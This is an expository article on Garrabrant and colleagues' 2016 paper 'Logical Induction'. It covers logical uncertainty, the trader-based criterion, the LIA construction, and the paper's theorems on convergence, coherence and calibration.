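# The 2016 paper "Logical Induction" by Garrabrant and colleagues

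## The problem before September 2016

*Logical Induction* is a paper about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, and released it in September 2016.

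Mathematicians hold beliefs of this kind all the time. The paper opens with two conjectures for which there was "quite a bit of evidence": the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, and the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, in November 2026. He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct that month in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The twin prime conjecture shows the difficulty better. When Yitang Zhang published a bound on the gap between primes in 2014, Garrabrant and his colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture. Probability theory is the natural place to look for how much they should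 have raised it, but it has no answer.

### Coins and digits

We can know what program a computer is running and still be unsure of its output. The program's input might depend on a coin toss we did not see, in which case we can't work out the output without learning how the coin fell. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and we have not done the calculation. We could settle that question with enough arithmetic, without observing anything new. This second kind of uncertainty is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has.

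Ordinary probability theory allows uncertainty about a coin flip but not about an uncomputed digit of π. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), since B holds in every case where A does. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so 1+1=2 implies φ. By the law, P(1+1=2) ≤ P(φ), so anyone who is certain that 1+1=2 must also be certain of φ. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so φ must have probability 0. Most people would give φ a probability of about 10%, which breaks the law in either case. The law allows uncertainty about whether a coin fell heads, because nothing we know implies that it did or rules it out.

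A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability already knows every consequence of what she believes, a hidden assumption that philosophers call *logical omniscience*. Real reasoners don't know all these consequences, yet some of their guesses are plainly better than others. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of a very large number N that nobody has tested for divisors. Based on the known density of primes, a sensible first guess for the probability that N is prime is 1/ln N. There was no standard that explained why this is a good guess and 90% is not.

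### The Dutch book argument

The classic standard for ordinary uncertainty comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as betting prices. Someone who gives rain a probability of 60% should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. If she also gives "no rain" 60%, a bookmaker can sell her both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one pays out, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this, each acceptable at her own prices but certain to lose money together. Someone whose prices obey the laws of probability is safe from every Dutch book, which is a large part of the case for obeying them.

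In de Finetti's version, a loss counts as certain if it occurs in every logically possible outcome. This causes no trouble for bets on rain, but it does for bets on the digits of π. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7 and our reasoner gives that a probability of 10%. A bookmaker who has computed the digit pays her 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is 7. The digit is 7 in every logically possible outcome, so she is certain to lose 90 cents, and this is a Dutch book. The bookmaker needed to know only one logical fact that she did not, so to be safe from all such bookmakers she would have to know every logical fact. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed this out in 1990 and, like Ian Hacking before him, called for a weaker condition that a limited reasoner could meet. Garrabrant and colleagues built their criterion on that idea.

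### Earlier attempts

The statistician I. J. Good saw the difficulty in 1950 and proposed loosening the probability laws for reasoners with limited resources. In 1967 Hacking proposed a different loosening, which lets a reasoner ignore P(A) ≤ P(B) until she has proved that A implies B. This removes the absurdity about 1+1=2, but it gives no guidance on the problem itself, which is how to reason before the proof arrives, when she only suspects a connection.

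Later authors took their vocabulary from Haim Gaifman's 1964 work. Given a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, an assignment of probabilities to all sentences is *coherent* if every theorem gets probability 1 and if P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever the theory proves that φ and ψ cannot both hold. Gaifman showed that a coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of complete, consistent extensions of the theory, each of which settles every sentence the axioms leave open. It can therefore represent uncertainty about undecidable sentences, but not about a digit of π, because the true claim about each digit is a theorem. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes coherence, which no program can compute, as the state of knowledge a reasoner would reach after thinking forever.

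A program can still revise its probabilities each day so that they converge to a coherent assignment. The obvious next step is to require this convergence, but the requirement is weak. A program could put 99% on a false claim about some computation until the day it runs the computation, then switch to 0, and still be coherent in the limit.

The MIRI researchers took Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction as a model of what a better answer might look like. Solomonoff considered a predictor that sees a sequence of bits and guesses the next one. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the sequence, and each program of length L gets a weight of about 2^(−L), so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. This predictor, the *universal semimeasure*, gives every computable sequence some probability and does as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount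 of error. It is uncomputable, but it defines an ideal of prediction that practical methods can imitate. In *New paper*, the MIRI post announcing *Logical Induction*, Soares presents the new algorithm as the universal semimeasure's counterpart for logical questions.

Solomonoff's predictor does not solve the logical problem, even if one encodes all the sentences one accepts as bits and feeds them in. Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) explains that nothing in the predictor marks the bits as sentences, so it ignores their logical consequences and even leaves some probability on the negations of sentences already accepted. Demski instead proposed a process that, in Hahn's description, draws sentences at random, each with probability proportional to 2^(−length). It keeps a sentence if it is consistent with those kept so far and discards it otherwise. Continued forever, this yields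 a complete theory, and the probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in it. A computer can approximate these probabilities.

The lottery handles proof well but makes poor use of statistics. Suppose we learn that exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100 have some property Q, and then pick an arbitrary number n in that range. The probability that n has Q should be 0.9, but under Demski's proposal it is near 0.5, according to the forum post *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. Roughly, this is because "n has Q" and "n lacks Q" are about equally long, so the lottery is about equally likely to draw either one.

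*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) sets two requirements for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. First, every sentence that could be true must have a probability above zero, because no evidence can raise a probability from zero. Second, a reasoner must be able to confirm universal laws. As she checks more cases of "every x has property ψ" and all of them hold, her confidence in the law should approach 1. This second requirement goes back to Gaifman. The paper proves that probabilities meeting both requirements exist and constructs some explicitly.

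But no computer can even approximate them. Will Sawin and Demski showed why at a MIRI workshop in July 2013. Their result, as summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2014), applies to any computable method that meets some plausible coherence conditions and becomes certain of every true statement of the form "for every x, ψ(x)". In the limit, such a method must give arbitrarily low probability to certain true statements of the next level of complexity, "for every x there is a y such that…".

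A self-referential sentence is enough to produce the effect. Let G be the sentence "on infinitely many days, the method gives G a probability below 1%". If G were false, then from some day onwards the method would always give G at least 1%. This would be a true law about every later day, and each instance could be checked by running the method, so the method's probability for the law would approach 100%. But the law implies that G is false, so a method with even modest coherence would have to push its probability for G towards 0, and therefore below 1%, which contradicts the law. So G is true, and if the method's probability for G settles at all, it settles at 1% or less. The same argument works with any other small number in place of 1%.

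Garrabrant and colleagues state that no method can be computable, coherent in the limit and guaranteed to assign every true universal law a probability that approaches 1. They gave up the third property to keep the first two.

### Why an AI safety group worked on this

MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), explains its reasons. Soares and Fallenstein were concerned that mistakes in AI systems more capable than their builders could be catastrophic. They thought that testing and intuition would not justify trusting such a system without a precise account of the problem it was supposed to solve. Their model for such an account was Claude Shannon's 1950 description of ideal chess as a search through the tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but it is hard to explain why a chess program's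 shortcuts work without having the tree in mind.

Logical uncertainty became a concern because nearly all real reasoning involves it. A system that weighs a plan, predicts what a piece of software will do, or designs its own successor has not had time to derive all the relevant consequences. The last case worried MIRI most. Game theory and standard probability theory both assume that this difficulty doesn't exist. A set of talk slides by Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues, titled *Logical Induction*, lists rational choice theory for agents that choose well and probability theory for agents that learn well from evidence, but has only a row of question marks for agents that think well with limited resources.

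Many people in the field did not accept one of the argument's premises. *MIRI update and fundraising case* describes MIRI as relatively pessimistic about making advanced AI safe without approaches "more theoretically principled than present-day machine learning techniques". This was one source of MIRI's disagreement with the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder whose advisers had reviewed its papers. Someone who expects safety to come from experiments on working systems has much less reason to care about an ideal theory of guessing whether mathematical statements are true.

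### Two algorithms that would not combine

The work that led to the paper began with late digits of π. In August 2014 Garrabrant, then a mathematician working on the question with Demski in Los Angeles, visited MIRI and discussed the probability that a sufficiently late digit is 0. Garrabrant recalls in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that he proposed what he called the Benford test soon afterwards. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines the test using a sequence of very large powers of 3. The third is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high, and probably nobody will ever learn its first digit. Benford's law, an observed pattern in the leading digits of many kinds of numbers, suggests that a fraction log₁₀ 2 of the numbers in the sequence, about 30.1%, begin with 1. An algorithm passes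 the test if its probabilities for "the first digit of the nth number is a 1" converge to that value. Writing the value into the program would defeat the purpose of the test, so the general version requires the right frequency on every sequence of sentences whose truth values look random to any sufficiently fast program.

It took until March 2015 to find an algorithm that passed, and Garrabrant thought it "really hacky and ugly". Worse, its probability for a fixed sentence did not obviously settle down over time. Demski's lottery converged to a coherent assignment of probabilities but did very badly on frequencies. Garrabrant set out to find one algorithm that would converge coherently and also get frequencies right.

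By April 2016 MIRI had a sharper version of each half. *Inductive Coherence* deals with patterns in what is provable. Suppose a fast program (one that runs in polynomial time) writes out an endless list of theorems whose shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially. The probability that an inductively coherent reasoner gives the nth theorem on its nth round of thinking must approach 1, even though the proofs may be far too long for it to find. Likewise, if a fast program lists triples of sentences of which exactly one is provably true, the sum of the three probabilities must approach 1. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a variant of Demski's lottery, which draws programs instead of single sentences, behaves this way. They also noted a shortcoming, that there was no reason to expect it to give 10% to "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7".

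*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) is about learning statistical patterns. A learner observes the results of small computations and uses a pool of forecasters to predict the results of much larger ones. The delay before it finds out whether a prediction was right grows without limit, which makes the forecasters hard to compare. Suppose the learner must predict one fair coin once, the next coin ten times, the next a hundred times, and so on, always before seeing that coin's result. The best forecast is 50% throughout. But a forecaster who always predicts heads with certainty will have the better total score about half the time, because the latest coin accounts for more than nine tenths of all predictions so far, and if it lands heads, the gain outweighs every earlier loss. Total and average scores therefore cannot identify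 the better forecaster. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor instead compared two forecasters only on a subsequence of predictions, each made after the result of the previous one was known. Their algorithm converges to the best possible predictions on any series where some forecaster in the pool already makes them, though with very weak bounds on how long that takes.

In MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), Soares reported that the methods for one subproblem did not seem to help with the other, and that the two sets of methods looked "quite difficult to reconcile". One set came from the tradition of putting probabilities on logical theories, and the other came from machine learning. He ended by asking whether a single algorithm could handle both subproblems.

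By Garrabrant's account, MIRI already had the answer. Walking to work in February 2016, he noticed that both kinds of failure would lose a reasoner money if its probabilities were treated as prices. One sort of gambler could get rich from prices that miss a frequency, and another from prices that never become coherent. A reasoner therefore avoids both failures if no gambler with finite starting wealth can win unlimited money from it. Taylor suggested considering only gamblers whose bets vary continuously with the prices, and that same day they showed that prices safe against all such gamblers exist. Cleaning up the theory took the next six months, and for much of that time the group was unsure whether to publish it.

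## The criterion and the algorithm of September 2016

The published criterion keeps Garrabrant's idea of treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices and asking who could get rich by trading at them. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must both buy and sell shares at her stated probability. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still introduces logical inductors by treating sentences as stocks.

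### Prices, theorems and plausible worlds

A *market* is a computable sequence of daily price lists. Each list assigns a rational price between 0 and 1 to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a large spreadsheet with a row for every sentence, in which the reasoner fills in one column a day. She has to write her beliefs down because the theory must distinguish what she already believes from what she could work out.

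Theorems come from outside the market, through a *deductive process*, which is a computable procedure that releases a growing finite list of sentences day by day. By day n, for instance, it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. We could also picture it as a shared database to which mathematicians submit computer-checked proofs. The reasoner tries to price sentences well before their proofs arrive.

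The value of a share is uncertain until the process settles its sentence, so the paper values shares using *plausible worlds*. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it respects Boolean logic and agrees with everything the process has released so far. Boolean logic covers only "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives. No plausible world makes both φ and "not φ" true, but one can make the 87,653rd digit of π both a 7 and an 8 until the released theorems rule that out. A plausible world can even make "every number is positive" true and "7 is positive" false, because Boolean logic treats a statement about every number as a single unit, unconnected to statements about particular numbers. The paper uses this weak standard because a program can check which combinations of truth values are still plausible for any finite set of sentences, whereas no program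 can check in general whether a set of sentences is consistent with arithmetic.

An earlier draft introduced Boolean logic through special trading rules, according to the forum post *Market Logic I*. Anyone who held equal amounts of S and "not S" could exchange them with the market maker for cash. If S cost 50 cents and "not S" cost 45, a trader could buy a fifth of a share of each for 19 cents and exchange them for 20. Such trades pushed the sum of the two prices towards $1. The published version needs no such rule because it lets traders bet on every Boolean combination of sentences, and the pair is worth exactly $1 in every plausible world.

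### Traders

A *trader* is a betting strategy that supplies an order for each day, such as "buy 3 shares of φ and sell 2 of ψ". Each quantity is a formula that may depend on any price up to and including that day's. One trader in the paper compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ". If the prices differ by δ, the trader buys δ shares of the cheaper sentence and sells δ shares of the more expensive one. At prices of 60 and 70 cents, it buys a tenth of a share for 6 cents and sells a tenth for 7 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the trader gains one cent whether they are true or false.

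This trader makes money without evaluating whether φ is true, or even what φ is about. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this an important difference from Solomonoff's predictor, where every hypothesis has to predict the whole sequence. A trader can correct one kind of inconsistency and ignore everything else.

The formulas may use prices, rational constants, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and division by numbers no smaller than 1. All of these are continuous, so a small enough change in prices changes an order only slightly. A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write down its formulas for day n in time polynomial in n. Polynomial time is mostly a convenient choice, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, an abridged version of the work, that it is not crucial to the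 definition. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give a quicker-to-compute but "dumber" market.

### Exploitation and the criterion

A trader pays cash when it buys and receives cash when it sells, always at the market's price. Its net worth in a given world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world, with the shares it has sold counted as debts. Write W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the net worth in world W after n days of trading. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

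{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, W is any world plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* then takes one sentence. A market satisfies it, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. A market that satisfies the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

In their August 2016 slides, Garrabrant and colleagues express the same condition as an implication: if a trader's lowest plausible net worth is above −∞, its highest must be below +∞. They also describe the approach as "a financial solution to the computer science problem of metamathematics".

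Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Let t be the day on which the deductive process releases "1+1=2". Before day t, the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost 50 cents on each share, or less than t/2 dollars in total. From day t onwards, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so after n days the trader is n/2 dollars ahead. The trader exploits the market because its losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit.

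Buying a share every day at 50 cents does not exploit the market if the process never settles the sentence. After n days the trader is n/2 dollars ahead in some plausible worlds and n/2 dollars behind in others. Its net worth has no lower bound, and the definition of exploitation requires one.

A trader can also exploit a market without buying any sentence that the process proves. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5. Once the process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is at least $5 ahead, even though the process never proves φ or ψ. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit, so a logical inductor must stop offering them.

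A trader counts as an exploiter if its gains grow without limit in some plausible worlds while its losses stay limited in all of them, even if it is not ahead in every one. One example is a trader that spends a dollar in total and accumulates ever more shares of a sentence that the process never refutes.

In other ways the criterion is much more lenient than de Finetti's ban on Dutch books. A bookmaker who has computed one digit of π can still win 90 cents from the reasoner. The reasoner can even lose a great deal of money to every trader and still satisfy the criterion, as long as no efficient trader with limited losses has winnings that grow without limit.

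### Why trades must vary continuously

The traders' orders depend on today's prices, but a reasoner who wants to avoid exploitation must take those orders into account when she sets the prices. This circularity can leave her with no safe price. Let χ be the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents", which arithmetic can express because the market is computable. If the price of χ is below 50 cents, say 40 cents, then χ is true and each share pays $1, but if the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and each share pays nothing.

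A trader could buy one share of χ when the price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. It would trade at every possible price and always gain at least 50 cents. Each time the deductive process settled a bet, the trader could make another on a new sentence of the same kind, constructed for a later day. Its gains would grow without limit in any market, so no market could meet a criterion that counted such traders.

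The continuity requirement excludes traders that jump from buying to selling at 50 cents. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must make no trade at some price in between. For example, it could buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and move steadily from buying to selling between the two, making no trade at exactly 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as a limit on how precisely traders can see prices, which prevents them from reacting to arbitrarily small differences.

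### Finding prices against one trader

The paper's main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The proof constructs one, called LIA, from three subroutines named MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. LIA has an advantage over ordinary market makers because it has access to the traders' formulas before it sets prices.

MarketMaker takes one trader's formulas for day n and finds prices at which that trader gains almost nothing. The formulas trade in a finite number k of sentences, so a list of their prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. A rule adjusts any such list by adding to each sentence's price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, but "Logical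 Induction" remarks that "it does the trick".

The rule maps the cube to itself and is continuous because the trader's formulas are, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, any sentence the trader buys must already have a price of $1, since otherwise the rule would raise it, and any sentence the trader sells must already have a price of $0. These trades cannot make a profit in any world, and the trader does not trade any other sentences.

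Brouwer's theorem proves that these prices exist but gives no way to find them, and they may be irrational. MarketMaker therefore searches through all lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. It can test each list because only finitely many combinations of truth values affect the result. The search must end because the trader's gain varies continuously with the prices, so rational prices close enough to the fixed point meet this limit. The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on keep the trader's total gain below $1, so the trader cannot exploit the market.

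### Combining every trader into one

A logical inductor must not be exploitable by any efficiently computable trader, and there are infinitely many of them. LIA combines them into a single trader that MarketMaker can handle. It can't simply add their orders together, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel out another's winnings.

Budgeter prevents this by limiting a trader's losses to b dollars. Each day it calculates, for every plausible world, how much of the budget remains and how much the new order could lose there. If the order could lose more than remains in some world, Budgeter scales the whole order down to fit. If 40 cents remain and the order could lose 80 cents, it halves the order. Once the original trader's net worth has reached −b in some plausible world, Budgeter stops its trading for good. If a trader's orders never risk exceeding the budget, Budgeter leaves them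 unchanged. Any trader that exploits a market has limited losses by definition, so some budget is large enough never to interfere with it.

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders, but no program can decide in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore list every pair of a program and a polynomial f. On day n they run the program for f(n) steps, and if it has not produced a valid order by then, the trader makes no trade that day. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and no inefficient ones.

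Trader k starts trading on day k. TradingFirm makes a copy of it for each budget of b = 1, 2, 3 and so on dollars, gives that copy a weight of 2^(−k−b), and adds everything up:

firm's order on day n = Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (order of trader k with a budget of b dollars).

The sum over b has infinitely many terms, but budgets above a certain size are too large to restrict trading on day n. The copies with those budgets are therefore identical, and a program can add them in one step. The weights also limit the firm's total loss to $2, because a copy with a budget of b dollars can lose the firm at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars, and these amounts add up to $2 over all k and b.

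### LIA and the proof

Each day, LIA runs TradingFirm on the earlier prices to get the firm's order as a formula in that day's prices. It then runs MarketMaker on that formula, and the prices MarketMaker finds are LIA's probabilities for the day.

No efficiently computable trader can exploit LIA. Suppose one does, and call it trader k on the list. Skipping its trades on the first k − 1 days changes its net worth by a limited amount, so it still exploits the market, and so does its copy with some sufficiently large budget b. TradingFirm holds a 2^(−k−b) share of that copy's trades, and all the other copies together can lose the firm at most $2. The firm's net worth is therefore at least 2^(−k−b) times the copy's net worth, minus $2. A fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, so the firm exploits LIA as well. This contradicts the way MarketMaker sets each day's prices, which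 keeps the firm's total gain below $1 in every world.

### An example with two traders

On day 2 the firm consists of traders 1 and 2. Suppose that neither has traded before and that both are interested in a single sentence φ, whose price is p. Trader 1 buys 0.9 − p shares, so it buys below 90 cents and sells above. Trader 2 buys 0.3 − p shares. These orders are too small for even the $1 budget to bind, so all copies of a trader place the same order and their weights simply add up. The total is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 for trader 1, and half of that, 1/4, for trader 2. The firm's order is

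½(0.9 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p,

which is zero at p = 0.7. At 70 cents, trader 1 buys 0.2 shares and trader 2 sells 0.4. After weighting, each comes to a tenth of a share, and the two cancel. The slides by Garrabrant and colleagues describe this effect, in which LIA balances its prices so that the traders "mostly trade with each other". The price is an average of the traders' opinions in which trader 1 counts twice as much as trader 2.

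LIA might not choose 70 cents, however. On day 2, MarketMaker only requires the firm's gain to be at most 2^(−2) dollars, or 25 cents, in any world. If φ is true, the firm gains (0.525 − 0.75p)(1 − p), and if φ is false, it gains (0.75p − 0.525)p. Both stay within 25 cents at any price from about 26 cents to a dollar, and LIA adopts whichever of these prices the search reaches first. The tolerance shrinks quickly, and if the firm placed the same order on day 10, the price would have to be within half a cent of 70 cents.

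The theorems affect prices only through the budgets. MarketMaker limits the firm's gain in every world, plausible or not, so it doesn't use what the deductive process has released. Suppose the process releases φ on day 3 and, leaving other traders aside, the price stays near 70 cents. Worlds in which φ is false are no longer plausible, so trader 1 now gains on every share it buys. Trader 2 loses about 12 cents a day, and after about nine days its $1 copy stops trading. This cuts its total weight from 1/4 to 1/8 and moves the balancing price to 78 cents. As its copies with larger budgets run out of money, the price approaches trader 1's figure of 90 cents. It then rises to $1 only because traders further down the list buy φ at any price below that. With all these traders acting at once, it is hard to explain why LIA gives a particular sentence its price. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge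 in the abridged version that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

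## What the paper proves and what it cannot guarantee

LIA's individual prices may be hard to explain, but the theorems about logical inductors follow from the logical induction criterion alone, so they hold for every market that meets it. Most of the proofs are by contradiction. If the prices lacked some desirable property, one could construct an efficiently computable trader that would profit from the flaw without limit while its losses stayed limited. A logical inductor allows no such trader, so its prices must have the property.

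### Buying low and selling high

The first theorem is that the price of every sentence φ, which is its probability Pₙ(φ) on day n, approaches a fixed limit P∞(φ) as n grows. If it did not, there would be rational numbers p and ε such that the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days and above p + ε on infinitely many others. For example, if p is 50 cents and ε is 10 cents, the price keeps returning to below 40 cents and to above 60. A trader could buy a share each time the price is below 40 cents and sell it once the price is above 60, gaining at least 20 cents per round, or 2ε in general.

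This trader jumps between buying, waiting and selling, which the continuity rule forbids. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore have it start buying as the price falls through p − ε/2, buy more the lower the price goes, and finish buying at p − ε. It sells in the same gradual way between p + ε/2 and p + ε. To limit its risk, it also never holds more than one share and never sells shares it does not have. If it instead bought a share every day the price was low, it might collect 10 shares before the first high price, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third, and its possible losses would be unlimited.

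Let H be the number of shares the trader holds after n days, and V the total number it has bought and sold. It pays at most p − ε/2 for each share and receives at least p + ε/2, so on every share traded it does at least ε/2 better than it would at a price of p. This gives

cash after n days ≥ (ε/2) × V − p × H.

The trader never holds more than one share, so it is never more than p dollars in debt. Each time the price swings from below p − ε to above p + ε and back, the trader sells a whole share at the high price and buys another at the low price. If the swings never stop, its cash grows without limit, and any share it still holds is worth at least zero in every world. The trader would then exploit the market, so a logical inductor's prices cannot swing this way forever. Nobody has to know p and ε in advance, because the criterion rules out exploitation by every efficient trader, including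 the one with the right values written into its program.

The limiting probabilities are also coherent in Gaifman's sense. Suppose the theory proves that φ and ψ cannot both hold, but the price of φ settles at 40 cents, ψ at 30 and "φ or ψ" at 60 instead of 70. Once the deductive process rules out φ and ψ both holding, a trader can sell one share each of φ and ψ for 70 cents in total and buy a share of "φ or ψ" for 60. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader gains 10 cents and can repeat the trade each day.

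### Ahead of the proofs

Demski's lottery was already coherent in the limit, and its later variant could also come to believe hard theorems ahead of their proofs. Logical inductors can do this too, a property called *provability induction*. If a fast program lists infinitely many theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1.

Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms are too weak to prove this in general. For any particular n, we can still prove the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program. The sentence is quick to write, but the run might last until day 2ⁿ or far beyond. By the theorem, once n is large enough, a logical inductor gives the nth sentence a probability close to 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after enough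 of them had turned out to be true.

If the probabilities did not approach 1, a trader could buy a share of φₙ on some day when it cost less than 1 − ε, wait for the proof, and then repeat this with a later sentence. It would gain at least ε each time and never have more than one unproved share at stake. To remain efficient, the trader checks for the proof for only a limited number of steps each day, so it may notice the proof late. It still exploits the market, because its profits can take any amount of time to accumulate, but for the same reason the argument gives no bound on how soon the inductor learns.

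The paper's phrase for results of this kind is "in a timely manner". An inductor assigns the values pₙ to the sentences φₙ in a timely manner if, for every ε > 0, there is some day N, however large, after which Pₙ(φₙ) always lies within ε of pₙ. Checking the nth sentence on the nth day is an arbitrary choice, since the theorem also applies to a list that goes through the same sentences two a day, or that reaches sentence n² on day n. By a related theorem, once the inductor has learned such a pattern, its probabilities for φₙ also stay near the right value on all days after n.

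Exactly one of the three sentences "the output on input n is 0", "… is 1" and "… is 2" is true, but the inductor may be unable to tell which. By the theorem on learned relationships, the sum of their probabilities on day n approaches 1 as n grows. If the sum kept exceeding 1 + ε, a trader could sell one share of each, collect more than 1 + ε dollars, and owe exactly $1 once the deductive process had settled all three sentences. The general version covers any linear inequality between truth values, provided a fast program can list the cases. For instance, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the sum of the seven probabilities approaches 3. The inductor can satisfy such a constraint long before it can identify which three are true.

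### Frequencies and calibration

When a sequence has no pattern that a fast program could find, the best a reasoner can do is use the overall frequency. The paper calls a sequence of decidable sentences *pseudorandom* with frequency p if a fraction p of them are true, both overall and in every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make. The rule may give sentences fractional weight, and it may use the market's prices as long as it depends on them continuously. On any such sequence, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p.

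The standard example concerns very remote digits of π. The nth sentence says that digit number Ack(n, n) is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height. If no efficient rule can pick out positions where 7s are unusually common or rare, the probabilities approach 10% as n grows. Each sentence's probability still ends up at 0 or 1 once the process has computed its digit. A trader pushes the price toward 10 cents by buying whenever it is below that by some margin, since on average a tenth of the trader's shares pay a dollar. Because the trader selects sentences based on their prices, the definition of pseudorandomness has to cover selection rules that use prices. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the digits are hard to predict.

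The paper proves that a logical inductor is *calibrated*. Suppose there are infinitely many days n on which it gives the nth sentence in a sequence a probability of about 30%. If the fraction of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 30%. This guarantee is weak on its own, because a reasoner whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can raise her success rate by giving 80% to a few things she is sure of. The paper therefore proves the stronger result that no efficient selection of sentences reveals a consistent bias, again provided that the fraction of true sentences in the selection converges.

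That proviso matters when, for example, the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in a cluster states that the same Ackermann digit of π is even. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence 50%. But as with the coins in the earlier work on unbounded delays, the latest cluster makes up more than nine tenths of the total, so the fraction of sentences that are true is above 90% after a true cluster and below 10% after a false one. The fraction swings between these extremes forever, and the reasoner looks well calibrated only on the rare days when it passes 50%. In such cases the calibration theorem guarantees only that the fraction comes arbitrarily close to the stated range infinitely often.

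The remedy is also similar to the earlier one. Some selections of the sentences are sparse enough that each answer arrives before the next prediction is due. If half the sentences in every such selection are true, the inductor's probabilities for the clustered sentences still approach 50%, no matter how bad its overall record looks.

### Sentences the axioms leave open

If the theory does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) is above 0, and if the theory does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) is below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *non-dogmatism*. Suppose the price of an unrefuted sentence fell towards 0. A trader with one dollar could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, a third for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but the number of shares it held would grow without limit, and there would always be a plausible world in which they all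 paid out.

A stronger version covers whole theories. The standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, form an infinite list. A reasoner who treated each axiom as an independent coin toss would give probability 0 to all of them holding together. A logical inductor that starts from pure logic gives them a positive joint probability in the limit if they are consistent.

Logical inductors can also predict observations. Add to the language an endless supply of new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, about which the theory says nothing, and read them as bits. For a finite string of bits σ, let P∞(σ) be the limiting probability that the sequence begins with σ, and let M(σ) be the probability that Solomonoff's universal semimeasure gives it. Then there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every σ,

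P∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ).

The reverse inequality fails for every constant. In the limit, an inductor gives positive probability to the set of sequences that encode complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic. The universal semimeasure gives this set probability 0. If that probability were positive, a program could use the semimeasure's computable approximations to compute such an extension, which no program can do. The comparison makes logical inductors look slightly better than they are, because P∞ is not computable either. An inductor only approaches P∞, and the theorem does not establish how good its predictions are on any given day.

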